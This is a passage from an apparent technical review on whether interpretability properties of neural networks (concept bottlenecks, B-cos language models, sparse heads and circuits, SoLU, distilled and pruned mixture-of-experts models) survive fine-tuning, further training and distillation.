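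The steady concept loss is weak evidence too, because it averages over all 33,732 concepts and nearly all of them are absent from any given chunk. In one test, the labeling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability for every chunk would have a loss of about 0.0023, which also rounds to 0.002. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which announced the base model, reports that the model detected known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, where 50% is chance. Repeating this more informative test after instruction tuning would show whether the units still respond to the right text.

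### Tuning with the interpretability losses on

Instruction tuning posed little risk to the labels. Madsen and colleagues had the tuning conversations labeled with concepts and kept the concept, reconstruction and independence losses, each weighted the same as the language-modeling loss. They also lowered the peak learning rate to one sixteenth of its pretraining value. They report no run without the extra losses, so the results don't show what would happen if someone downloaded the model and fine-tuned it in the usual way.

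The layer's structure suggests that the language-modeling loss alone would not keep the labels accurate. The residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts always add up to h, and the model's predictions and loss are the same whatever values the concepts have. When training drops the residual, the loss depends on k̂ + û, but not on how that sum divides between named and unnamed concepts. Fine-tuning would also change h, so the concept layer would have to detect concepts in hidden states unlike those it was trained on.

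An experiment with smaller models shows that concept labels can be less accurate without any effect on performance. Madsen and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with the concept loss. In one, the layer kept using the correct concepts half the time, while in the other it gradually switched entirely to the model's own predictions. The two models predicted text equally well, but concept alignment reached about 3.7 in the first and stalled near 2.6 in the second. Steerling-8B made the same switch during mid-training without losing alignment, so the correct concepts may matter mainly while the model is first learning them.

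Most of the measures are also close to what the training optimizes. The concept and independence losses are themselves training losses, and the reconstruction loss and dropping the residual both push concept contribution up. Alignment is the least tied to training of the four, but mid-training still included a loss that rewarded the model for using a concept's typical words when that concept's vector was added.

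That loss was part of an effort to make steering work. Madsen and colleagues steer the model toward a concept by adding the concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers. A language model then scores the text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept and for how well it reads. After pretraining, the average scores were 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Rarer concepts responded poorly, and roughly a third never activated at any strength, although contribution and alignment looked healthy. Madsen and colleagues attributed this to the model never having encountered added vectors during training, so they included short steering phases in mid-training. The scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06.

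The model was instruction-tuned without the steering losses, and the paper gives no steering scores for the tuned model. This is a serious gap, because steering tests had already revealed a failure that the other measures missed.

Training stopped before reinforcement learning. Madsen and colleagues suggest rewards that refer to concepts as future work, but there is not yet a counterpart to the studies of routing drift in MoE models. Keeping the concept loss on during reinforcement learning would be harder, because the model would be learning from its own new responses and each one would need concept labels. An owner would still have reason to continue training, because the tuned model averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for Llama 3 8B, which was trained with much more compute.

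### Do the concepts drive the model's decisions?

A short forum post about the February release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the more basic objection that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable "without the attributed concepts actually having causal effect on the model's decisions". The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", an informal name for training a model on the signals people use to check it.

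The exact split of each logit answers part of this objection because each concept's term, unlike a probe's reading, is part of the sum that produces the output. In the "court" example, if a user sets the "criminal law" concept to zero and leaves the other parts unchanged, the logit falls by exactly 1.8, from 4.0 to 2.2.

But the split would be just as exact if the model detected the wrong concepts. Suppose the layer detects criminal law only half as strongly, so that the concept adds 0.9 instead of 1.8. The residual then rises from 0.3 to 1.2, and the logit is still 4.0. Madsen and colleagues warn that a dominant residual would leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

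Experiments are therefore needed to show how much the model relies on its concepts. When Guide Labs removed the residual from the base model, the model's scores on several benchmarks fell only slightly, so the known and unknown concepts together must provide most of the information those tasks need. Removing the unknown concepts as well would show how much the known ones provide. The residual still seems to help during training, since a small model trained without one was clearly worse at predicting text.

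The split also covers only the model's last step. The concept layer receives h after 32 transformer layers have computed it. If those layers make "guilty" more likely because of a defendant's name, the concept layer might still attribute the word to criminal law. The user would have an accurate account of how h became a word, but not of why h had that value. Madsen and colleagues accordingly say that they don't consider the whole model understandable.

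A concept can also have the wrong name even when its number is right. In an example from the paper, a concept named "sports" also carries information about gender. The split correctly gives the effect of changing that concept, but someone who reads only the name would misunderstand what changed.

### Adding concepts during fine-tuning

Madsen and colleagues argue that interpretability constraints work best during pretraining, while the model is forming its representations, and that adding them in fine-tuning gives weaker guarantees. CB-LLM takes the second route. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, use it to turn a pretrained language model into a text classifier with named concepts:

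1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as typical features of a positive movie review.
2. A separate model scores how similar each text is to each concept.
3. A correction step sets a concept's score to zero if the text belongs to a different class from the concept, or if the score is negative.
4. Fine-tuning trains the language model and a new concept layer to match these scores.
5. A sparse linear layer learns to predict the class from the concepts.

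CB-LLM was about as accurate as an ordinary fine-tuned model. On movie reviews, CB-LLM scored 94.1% and the ordinary model 94.6%. On encyclopedia entries with 14 classes, they scored 99.3% and 99.2%. Without the correction step, CB-LLM scored 90.1% on the movie reviews.

The correction step may raise accuracy partly by changing what the concepts mean. Suppose "superb acting" is on the list for positive reviews. A negative review that praises the acting but criticizes the plot gets a target of zero for that concept. The unit learns to respond to superb acting only in positive reviews, so it leaks information about the answer even before further training.

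*Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a test in which people judge whether the texts that activate a unit most strongly are related to its concept. This test would probably not reveal that a unit for "superb acting" stays silent on negative reviews that praise the acting, because the texts people see would mostly be positive reviews with the same praise.

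If an owner later fine-tunes the whole classifier only on correct answers, each class score will still be a weighted sum of the concept units, because that is built into the network. But step 4 matched the units to their names, and a penalty in step 5 made the last layer sparse. The classifier may lose both properties unless the owner repeats or continues those steps. Retraining only the last layer is safer because it leaves the units unchanged.

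Repeating the steps is fairly quick. Scoring the largest datasets, with 560,000 training texts each, took about 1.6 hours. The concepts would then match their names again, but only because the owner had rebuilt them. A new task may also require a new list of concepts, since *Concept Layers* (2025) points out that CB-LLMs remain specific to their tasks.

Sun and colleagues also built a version that generates text, with a side channel next to the named concepts. In their survey, Gao and colleagues explain how such designs use adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from the side channel. Steerling-8B's independence loss has the same purpose. If later training leaves out the adversarial part, the information can return to the side channel, and interventions on the named concepts will have less effect.

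### Explanations that stay exact whatever the weights

B-cos language models explain a prediction by how much each input token contributed to it, and don't use named concepts. In an ordinary network, splitting an output among the input tokens leaves something over, because many layers add a constant, called a bias, that belongs to no token. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, remove all the biases and replace each linear operation with

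ŵ·x × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1),

where x is the input, ŵ is a weight vector of length 1 and cos(x, ŵ) measures how closely they point in the same direction. With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear operation. A larger B suppresses weak matches. For inputs of length 1, cosines of 0.8 and 0.2 give outputs of 0.8 and 0.2 when B is 1, but about 0.72 and 0.09 when B is 1.5. The stronger match now counts eight times as much as the weaker one instead of four times.

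For any given input, the whole network then amounts to multiplying that input by a single matrix, and the tokens' contributions add up exactly to the output. This is true for any weights, so fine-tuning can't undo it unless someone puts the biases back. The internal parts also have no labels that fine-tuning could make wrong. However, the explanation covers only the input. It can show that the word "dull" lowered a review's score, but not what any unit inside the model does.

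Wang and colleagues tested B-cos versions of BERT, a small language model, on news, movie reviews and hate speech. They hid the tokens that an explanation ranked most important and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. On movie reviews, the average drop was 75 points for the B-cos explanations and 58 for the best separate explanation tool applied to an ordinary BERT. Accuracy on movie reviews was about 4 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, but the difference was small on the other two tasks.

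In one experiment, they converted BERT to a B-cos model and trained it further on unlabeled text before fine-tuning it on movie reviews. To test the explanations, they joined passages from different classes and measured how much of the positive contribution to each class came from the matching passage. Attention weights, which are the same for every class, score 50%.

| Passes over unlabeled text | Passes over the task | Accuracy | Contribution from the matching passage |
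|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 89.9% | 70.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 89.8% | 65.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 90.4% | 71.2% |
| 10 | 5 | 91.1% | 75.1% |
| 20 | 5 | 91.8% | 76.7% |

The models' explanations were good after fine-tuning, and best in the models with the most B-cos training beforehand. But Wang and colleagues measured the explanations only after fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning made them better or worse. The contributions add up exactly in every row of the table, but between a quarter and a third of the positive contribution came from the wrong passage.

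Fine-tuning can also teach a B-cos model to rely on the wrong words. In the hate speech data, annotators labeled 49% of the test examples containing the word "black" as toxic. An ordinary BERT labeled 53% of these examples toxic, while B-cos models labeled 57% toxic with B = 1.5 and 74% with B = 2.5. Wang and colleagues point out that the explanations can help people find such biases, since they show how much the word contributed to the prediction. A person would still have to notice that the word is a bad reason for the prediction.

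## Do sparse heads and sparse circuits stay readable after more training?

Sparse designs aim to make the inside of a network readable by leaving so few connections that a person can follow each one, whereas B-cos models explain only the effect of the input. After further training, the remaining connections are easy to count, but it is harder to find out whether they still link the same things. For some of these designs, nobody seems to have published a test of this.

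### How a penalty leaves a few inputs per class

Wong and colleagues fit their sparse head with an elastic-net penalty, which falls on both the squares and the absolute values of the weights. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, and let b be the weight that fits the data best without a penalty. The penalized weight is then

β = sign(b) × max(|b| − λα, 0) / (1 + λ(1 − α)),

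where λ is the strength of the penalty and α is the share that falls on absolute values. With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.9, weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.15 become 0.80, 0.31 and 0. If the penalty fell only on squares (α = 0), they would become 0.83, 0.42 and 0.13, so all three features would stay in use.

Wong and colleagues fitted heads at many values of λ and chose the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. They then tested how much of each head's accuracy came from the features with the largest weights. With only the top ten features per class, the sparse ImageNet head lost 2.5 points of accuracy and the dense head lost 15.6. On a task of recognizing toxic comments, using only the top five features lowered the sparse head's accuracy from 82.5% to 82.3%. The dense head's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 55.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A short list of top features can therefore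 be badly misleading as an explanation of a dense head, though it is nearly complete for a sparse one.

### The same head over different features

If a model's owner freezes its sparse head and retrains the layers below, the list of features for each class stays the same, but the features may come to respond to something else. The ImageNet head turns 2,048 features into 1,000 scores, so there are at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features could change without affecting any score. The same is true of a dense head. Sparsity leaves a person fewer features to check, but it doesn't prevent their meanings from changing.

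If the owner trains the head as well and drops the penalty, the sparsity disappears, because a weight of zero changes as soon as its feature is active on an example the model gets partly wrong. Refitting the head with the penalty restores the sparsity, and Wong and colleagues' solver takes only hours to do this for ImageNet on one graphics processor, but somebody then has to describe the chosen features again.

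A new inspection can reveal side effects of training meant to correct a bias. Toxic-BERT treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and other researchers trained Debiased-BERT to correct this. Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse head to each model and drew word clouds of the words its features responded to. In Toxic-BERT, identity words made up 27% of the clouds for features that counted toward toxicity. In Debiased-BERT, they no longer appeared in those clouds but made up 43% of the clouds for features that counted against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to one toxic sentence lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, enough to change the classification from toxic to non-toxic.

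The retrained model had not learned to ignore identity words, and counting the features in its head would not have revealed this. However, the example compares two models with separately fitted heads, so it doesn't trace individual features through fine-tuning. The score changes were also small, and the sentences Wong and colleagues show were already close to the threshold.

### Random concepts can score well

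A bottleneck's head can do well even if the concepts are meaningless, as Mahinpei and colleagues found with random ones. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove this for a common design in which a frozen network computes d features z, a linear layer turns them into k concept scores, and a linear head predicts the answer. They fill the concept layer with random numbers and ask how closely the best possible head can imitate a classifier w·z + b that uses the features directly. The expected squared error is at most

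λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most. With 512 features, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 reduce the error to zero.

The head succeeds by undoing the random mixing. Suppose a random layer turns two features, z₁ and z₂, into a "striped" score of z₁ + 2z₂ and a "feathered" score of 3z₁ − z₂. Then z₁ = (striped + 2 × feathered)/7, so a head can recover the original feature even though neither name means anything. Undoing the mixing usually requires many concepts at once, more than a sparse head can use.

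Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing bottlenecks at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero weights per class. If the head uses 4, 5 and 6 concepts for three classes, the NEC is 5. They compared random concepts with a label-free bottleneck and with their own model, VLG-CBM, which trains its concepts on labels from an object detector. The table gives accuracies at an NEC of 5. The features come from either CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, or a ResNet, an ordinary image classifier.

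| Data and features | Random concepts | Label-free bottleneck | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

A low NEC usually separates random concepts from meaningful ones, but the last row is an exception. With five random concepts per species, the model identified 68.9% of the birds, far more than the label-free bottleneck did. The features may already have separated the species so well that even random mixtures of them were useful, especially since the head could select from 512 mixtures. High accuracy with few concepts therefore doesn't prove that the concepts match their names.

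Limiting the NEC does make the explanation complete. On the birds, Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each species. This changed 0.1% of the predictions of VLG-CBM, which limits the NEC. In designs without that limit, it changed 49% of the label-free bottleneck's predictions and up to 98% in two others.

Later work also counts concepts but still finds leakage. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses a generalization called the number of contributing concepts and argues that VLG-CBM still leaks because its labels depend on the class. The detector searches a photograph only for concepts on the list for that photograph's class. If "red crown" is on the list for one species but not for another that also has one, the unit learns to stay off for the second species, so its value reveals which species is present. *If Concept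 Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports that VLG-CBM largely avoided leakage on one dataset but had a leakage score of 92% on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, where an ordinary bottleneck scored about 41%.

### How much a sparse head limits leakage

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical measure of how much information about gender gets through a sparse head. Tong, Salaun and colleagues trained models to recognize 200 activities, such as frying, in photographs of people. Their bottleneck used CLIP to score each image against concepts such as "a stove", most of which have nothing to do with gender. They then measured bias amplification, which is how much better someone can guess a person's gender from the model's predictions than from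 the true activities. For this comparison, they added enough random errors to the true activities to match the model's performance.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Dense layer on CLIP features, no concepts | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Bottleneck with a sparse head | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| Bottleneck using only each image's strongest concepts | 43.4% | 7.8% |
| The same, also trained against predicting gender | 42.7% | 6.3% |

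The sparse head removed very little of the bias and was not very sparse. For one photograph of frying, 332 concepts contributed to the score. The strongest were sensible, such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", but the weakest 307 together contributed about as much as the top eight. With only the top 25, the model changed its answer to "cooking". Stronger penalties made the models fairer but much less accurate. With an average of 31 concepts per activity, accuracy fell to about 12%. Srivastava and colleagues found a far smaller loss at an NEC of 5, perhaps because their concepts were better or they used a solver designed for sparse models.

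Tong and colleagues then removed the concepts most closely tied to gender and retrained the head. To their surprise, bias amplification did not fall. It did fall, by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, when they kept the old head and set the same kind of concepts to zero at test time. They suggest that the retrained head drew gender information from other concepts. CLIP stayed frozen, so only the head's use of the concepts could have changed. But the differences in bias are small.

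### Sparse weights throughout the network

Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code. These models are sparse in every layer, not just the last. They start dense, and the share of nonzero weights falls gradually over roughly the first half of training. The models also keep only about a quarter of the values passed between operations, which limits how many units are active at once. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a list with one bracket or two.

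For each task, they look for the smallest circuit that can do it:

1. Give every node a switch. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the model's internal state.
2. When a switch is off, fix the node at its average value over the pretraining data, so that it carries no information about the current input.
3. Train the switches, but not the model's weights, to minimize the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on.
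4. Stop at a fixed task loss, usually 0.15, and count the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

The roughly 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models comes from this count, averaged over the tasks. Gao and colleagues also checked each circuit by removing it and keeping the rest of the model, which severely damaged performance on the task.

Researchers also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The model detects nested lists by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens. Three open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.3, but three in 60 tokens give 0.05, which could fall below the threshold for "nested". As expected, the full model closed long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

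The circuits are less isolated than they appear in their diagrams. The four main components of the circuit that closes strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Further training on another task could change the other 32 and give the same components additional functions, while the string-closing circuit looked the same. Even before further training, only some of the nodes responded to a single concept across all the pretraining data.

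The circuits also may not describe what the models really do. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits differ from the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test and that their circuits fail a stricter one, which requires any two values with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable. A circuit found after fine-tuning could therefore differ from the original even if the model still solved the task in the same way.

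### What fine-tuning could do to the zeros

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a weight-sparse transformer, either with the zero weights fixed or with them free to change. But the training procedure implies what each choice would preserve.

| Treatment of zero weights | Number of connections | Which connections exist | What they compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to change | Rises at once | Changes | Can change |
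| Held at zero | Stays the same | Stays the same | Can change |
| Only the largest weights kept after each step | Stays the same | Can change | Can change |

A sparse circuit can survive at first when further training allows its zero weights to change. Suppose a unit has 2,000 inputs, each with a value of at most 1, and only four nonzero weights of 0.5. Adam, a common optimizer, initially moves each weight by about the learning rate. If that rate is 0.00001, the 1,996 new connections can together change the unit's input by at most about 0.02 after one step, while the original four contribute up to 2. After 1,000 steps in the same direction, the new connections could change the input by up to about 20. Real updates partly cancel out, so the change would usually be smaller, but the original connections could eventually contribute only a small part of the unit's input.

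Keeping the zero weights at zero gives stronger protection, since a unit can then take input only from its original few sources. What those inputs represent can still change, and so can the values of the remaining weights. For example, reversing the sign of one weight could turn a unit that detects double quotation marks into one that detects single ones, without adding or removing a connection.

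The third method, which Gao and colleagues use in pretraining, keeps the number of connections constant but lets a new connection replace an old one whenever the new one has a larger weight. A researcher could detect these replacements by measuring the share of original connections that survive, much as the top-k overlap does for experts.

Gao and colleagues found that training sparse models on more text improved their predictions but generally made their circuits larger, even though the sparsity constraint stayed on. So limiting the number of connections may not be enough to keep a model as readable as it was. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers compared training runs of different lengths and did not retrain a finished model on something new.

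*How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?* reports a more hopeful result. It studies dense models in artificial settings, including transformers built to carry out known programs, and finds that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities and mostly added a minimal transformation on top of them. If the same were true of weight-sparse models, the old circuits might survive with a small addition. But that addition could change when the model uses a circuit, in which case a correct description of the circuit alone would no longer predict the output.

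### Bridges to a dense model

Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of their developers calls this "terrible" and says having to pretrain a special model is a downside. Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one.

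The method trains the sparse model together with a set of bridges, which translate between its internal states and the dense model's before each attention or neuron layer. One part of the training loss compares the translated states with the real ones. Another part uses mixed models, in which one model computes the first layers and the other finishes from the translated state, and penalizes predictions that differ from the dense model's.

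In one test, Gao and colleagues gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. They computed how the sparse model's "quote type" channel would change if the mark were single, then used the bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They describe these results as preliminary.

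Fine-tuning the dense model would leave the sparse model and its labels unchanged, so they would still describe the earlier dense model. An owner could check for this by rerunning the mixed models and comparing their predictions with the fine-tuned model's. If the predictions differed more than they did before fine-tuning, the bridges and probably the sparse model would need retraining. Even a close match wouldn't rule out a change in how the dense model computes its predictions.

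### Adding sparsity late

Developers can also add sparsity to a model after pretraining. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this for attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. When an attention head processes token i, it compares a query qᵢ with a key kⱼ for each earlier token j. Their method adds a gate that is open with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where σ is the sigmoid function. A closed gate blocks all information from token j. For example, if qᵢ·kⱼ is −5, the gate is open less than 1% of the time.

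Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the language-modeling loss below a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the limit and eases when it is above. Draye and colleagues set the limits slightly above the original losses, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo-7B. After training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its possible connections between tokens and OLMo used 0.44%. OLMo also kept most of its performance on a range of benchmarks.

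The circuits became much smaller. Draye and colleagues needed 61 attention heads in the original GPT-2 to account for 90% of its preference for the right answer in a letter-copying task, and 9 in the sparse version. Across several tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens.

This shows that further training can make a model easier to read when the training objective includes sparsity. It is unknown whether the sparsity would survive further training without that objective. The gates depend on the queries and keys, which any later training can change, so no gate is permanently closed. If opening a gate lowered the loss on a new task, ordinary fine-tuning would tend to open it. Draye and colleagues leave the use of their sparsity penalty in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to future work.

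A developer could instead add sparsity last, after all other training. But Draye and colleagues sparsified pretrained models on ordinary text. Doing the same to a chat model might weaken what it learned from instruction tuning, unless the data and the limit on the loss also covered conversations. The method also leaves the neuron layers dense, so it makes the routes between tokens easier to follow, but not the computation at each token.

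### A readable layer and the step after it

SoLU, the activation function that makes neurons compete, shows how training can use a component next to the readable one to get around a constraint. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, define it as

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where softmax turns the values in a layer into positive shares that add up to 1. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A value concentrated in one neuron survives, with (4, 0, 0, 0) staying about the same, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. This discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

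SoLU alone made models perform as if they were 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a normalization step after it, which subtracts the average of the values and divides by their standard deviation. They then showed people the texts that most strongly activated each neuron, without revealing which model the neuron came from. People found a single plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons in SoLU models with up to 40 layers, compared with 35% in ordinary models. With 64 layers, the gap narrowed, with 42% for SoLU models and 33% for ordinary ones.

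Elhage and colleagues suspect that performance recovered partly because normalization amplifies what SoLU suppresses. After SoLU, the values (4, 4, 0, 0) become about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0), and (1, 1, 0, 0) become about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). Normalization turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1), so later layers receive the same input for the strong pattern and the weak one. When they examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", they found many more unrelated examples among its weak activations after normalization than before. They later became more pessimistic about their original test, because strong activations reveal little about what a neuron does when it is weakly active.

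This happened during the original training, and Elhage and colleagues did not fine-tune the models. But the example shows why fine-tuning could make it worse. If further training reduced a pattern from (4, 4, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0, 0), the values that people read would fall from 1.96 to 0.37, but everything after the normalization, including the task loss, would stay the same.

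## What survives distillation into another model?

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model whose parts already have labels, whereas distillation leaves that model unchanged and trains a second one. The labels carry over to the second model only if it has parts that do the same jobs and people can find those parts.

### What the student has to match

In the standard method, the student learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible answer. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, write the loss as

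(1 − α) × error on the true labels + α × T² × KL(teacher, student),

where KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and α sets how much that counts. The temperature T divides the scores before the model turns them into probabilities. If a teacher scores "husky" 4, "wolf" 2 and "teapot" 0, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2% at T = 1, and 51%, 31% and 19% at T = 4. A higher temperature therefore gives the student more information about which wrong answers resemble the right one.

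This loss doesn't refer to the teacher's experts, concept units or connections, and the student may not have such parts. Even a student with the same design and identical outputs can mix the concepts differently, as in the knee example. Some methods, such as FitNets, also train the student's hidden layers to resemble the teacher's. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) matches only the outputs and leaves matching the hidden layers to later work.

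### How a student rearranges its teacher

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its 6-layer student, DistilGPT2. Both models had to continue a number sequence scattered through other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". Haskins and Adams disabled one component at a time by replacing its activations with averages from scrambled prompts. They kept the components that, when disabled, reduced the model's preference for the right number by at least 20%, then worked out what each one did.

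| Job of the attention head | Change in preference when disabled, teacher | Change in preference when disabled, student |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | −28% | No such head |
| Detects numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves numbers to the last position | −42% | −73% |
| Finds the number to continue from | −35% | −78% |

Three of the four jobs survived distillation, but in different places. For example, the number detector was in layer 4 of the teacher and layer 2 of the student. One neuron layer in the student did the work of two in the teacher, and a teacher layer that pushed toward the wrong number had no counterpart in the student. So labels copied by position would be wrong, but a person could restore some of them by checking what each part does.

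The student also relied much more on single heads, possibly because it has half as many layers to share the work. Comparing it with a six-layer model trained without a teacher would show how much distillation itself contributes.

Haskins and Adams pair every teacher component with the most similar student component to compare the models without inspecting each part. For each pair, they multiply the similarity by 1 minus the difference in the two components' influence on the task, then average the results. A pair with similarity 0.9 and influences of 0.4 and 0.9 contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. On number sequences, GPT-2 and its student scored 0.95, BERT and its student 0.89, and Llama-3.1-8B and a student half its size 0.98.

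These scores look high partly because even two models that aren't teacher and student can score high on this scale. GPT-2 scored 0.77 with DistilBERT, which is not its student. Haskins and Adams conclude that models can perform similarly but have different internal mechanisms, and point out that the BERT pair was closer in performance than the GPT-2 pair but less aligned. But BERT only slightly preferred the right number and its student preferred the wrong one, so their outputs did differ in an important way.

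### Why distillation can raise interpretability scores

Earlier work found that distillation made networks easier to interpret. In *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability* (2023), Han, Kim and colleagues trained the same image classifier with and without a teacher and counted its concept detectors. For each unit in the last convolutional layer, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with regions that people had outlined and named. A unit counted as a detector if the overlap was more than 5% of the combined area. The network had 275 detectors without a teacher and 312 with one. *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (2020) had similarly found that students encoded more task-relevant concepts and fewer irrelevant ones than networks trained on the raw data.

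Han and colleagues attribute the student's additional detectors to the information about similar classes in the teacher's probabilities. For a photograph of a border collie, the teacher also assigns some probability to other breeds, which helps the student learn what dogs have in common. Results from label smoothing support this explanation, since spreading a little probability evenly over all classes reduced the number of detectors to 219. But most of the improvement from distillation was in scene detectors, which made up 33 of the 37 additional detectors, and the number of units aligned with a single concept rose only from 162 to 166.

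This result is compatible with *Distilled Circuits* because the two studies make different comparisons. Han and colleagues compare a student with the same network trained alone, while Haskins and Adams compare a student with its teacher. A student can have more readable units than it would have had without a teacher and still lack the teacher's units. Counting detectors doesn't show whether any particular label carried over from the teacher.

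Relying more heavily on the teacher can also make explanations worse. Czufarow and Babin distilled a 152-layer image classifier into a 34-layer one and used heatmaps to estimate which pixels influenced its answers. With little weight on the teacher (α = 0.1), accuracy rose by 1% and the coarse heatmaps covered the objects slightly better than before distillation. With heavy weight (α = 0.9), accuracy fell by 2.3% and all four heatmap measures got worse, one by 27%. The share of a finer heatmap that fell on the object dropped by about 8% or more in every setting, although a second measure of the same heatmap improved in two settings. The heatmaps come from separate explanation tools, so these results provide little evidence about individual units.

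### From experts to a dense model

Developers distill MoE models into dense ones to save memory, since an MoE model must keep all its experts loaded. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, did this with Qwen3-30B-A3B. In their best version, they chose 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, copied them side by side into one dense layer and removed the router. If the 8 experts get equal weight, the layer's output becomes

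y = ⅛ Σ Eᵢ(x), with the sum running over the same eight experts for every token.

They then trained this student to match the teacher's probabilities.

At the start of distillation, each copied block computes the same function as the original expert, but it now runs on every token. An expert that used to close LaTeX brackets now also contributes to recipes and court rulings, which it wasn't trained to handle. Much of the apparent selectivity of MoE neurons comes from how the router sorts tokens, so the expert's label may become inaccurate before distillation changes any weights.

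The copied weights helped. After a short distillation, the student averaged 43.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 32.7% for a student with random weights in place of the experts and 79.7% for the teacher. The choice of experts also mattered. Students built from the most frequently used experts averaged about 37%, while those built from experts that the router chose confidently and whose outputs differed from one another averaged about 43%. Kim and colleagues conclude that diverse specialists are a better starting point than generalists.

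These results measure accuracy, so they don't establish that a block keeps its specialty while distillation retrains it. The same is true of the older conversions in *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024). One of them, OneS, kept 61.7% of the MoE model's advantage on ImageNet and 88.2% on language tasks. To check whether any of the experts' roles survive, researchers could label the eight experts in the teacher, distill it, and then disable each of the student's blocks in turn. If a label still fits, disabling that block should hurt the student's predictions most on the text the label describes. Repeating the test on a student that started with random blocks would show how much of that pattern arises by chance.

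### Removing and merging experts

Other methods shrink an MoE model but keep its router, either by deleting experts (pruning) or by averaging several into one (merging). Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, explain why merging does more damage to distinct roles. Suppose the router gives experts i and j a combined weight of gᵢ + gⱼ, and a share r of it goes to expert i. A merged expert has to use a fixed share a instead. If merging simply mixed the experts' outputs, the average squared error would be

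E[(gᵢ + gⱼ)² × (r − a)² × ‖Eᵢ(x) − Eⱼ(x)‖²].

If r is 0.9 for code and 0.1 for legal text, a merged expert with a = 0.5 is wrong for both. The error disappears only if the two experts do the same thing or the router always mixes them in the same proportion.

In models with many experts, Lasby and colleagues found that merging experts shrank the spread of their outputs in late layers by up to 100 times, while pruning left the surviving experts' outputs in place. The labels on a pruned model's experts can still become incomplete, because the surviving experts also receive the tokens that used to go to the deleted ones. The researchers did not retrain the models afterwards, so these effects come from compression alone.

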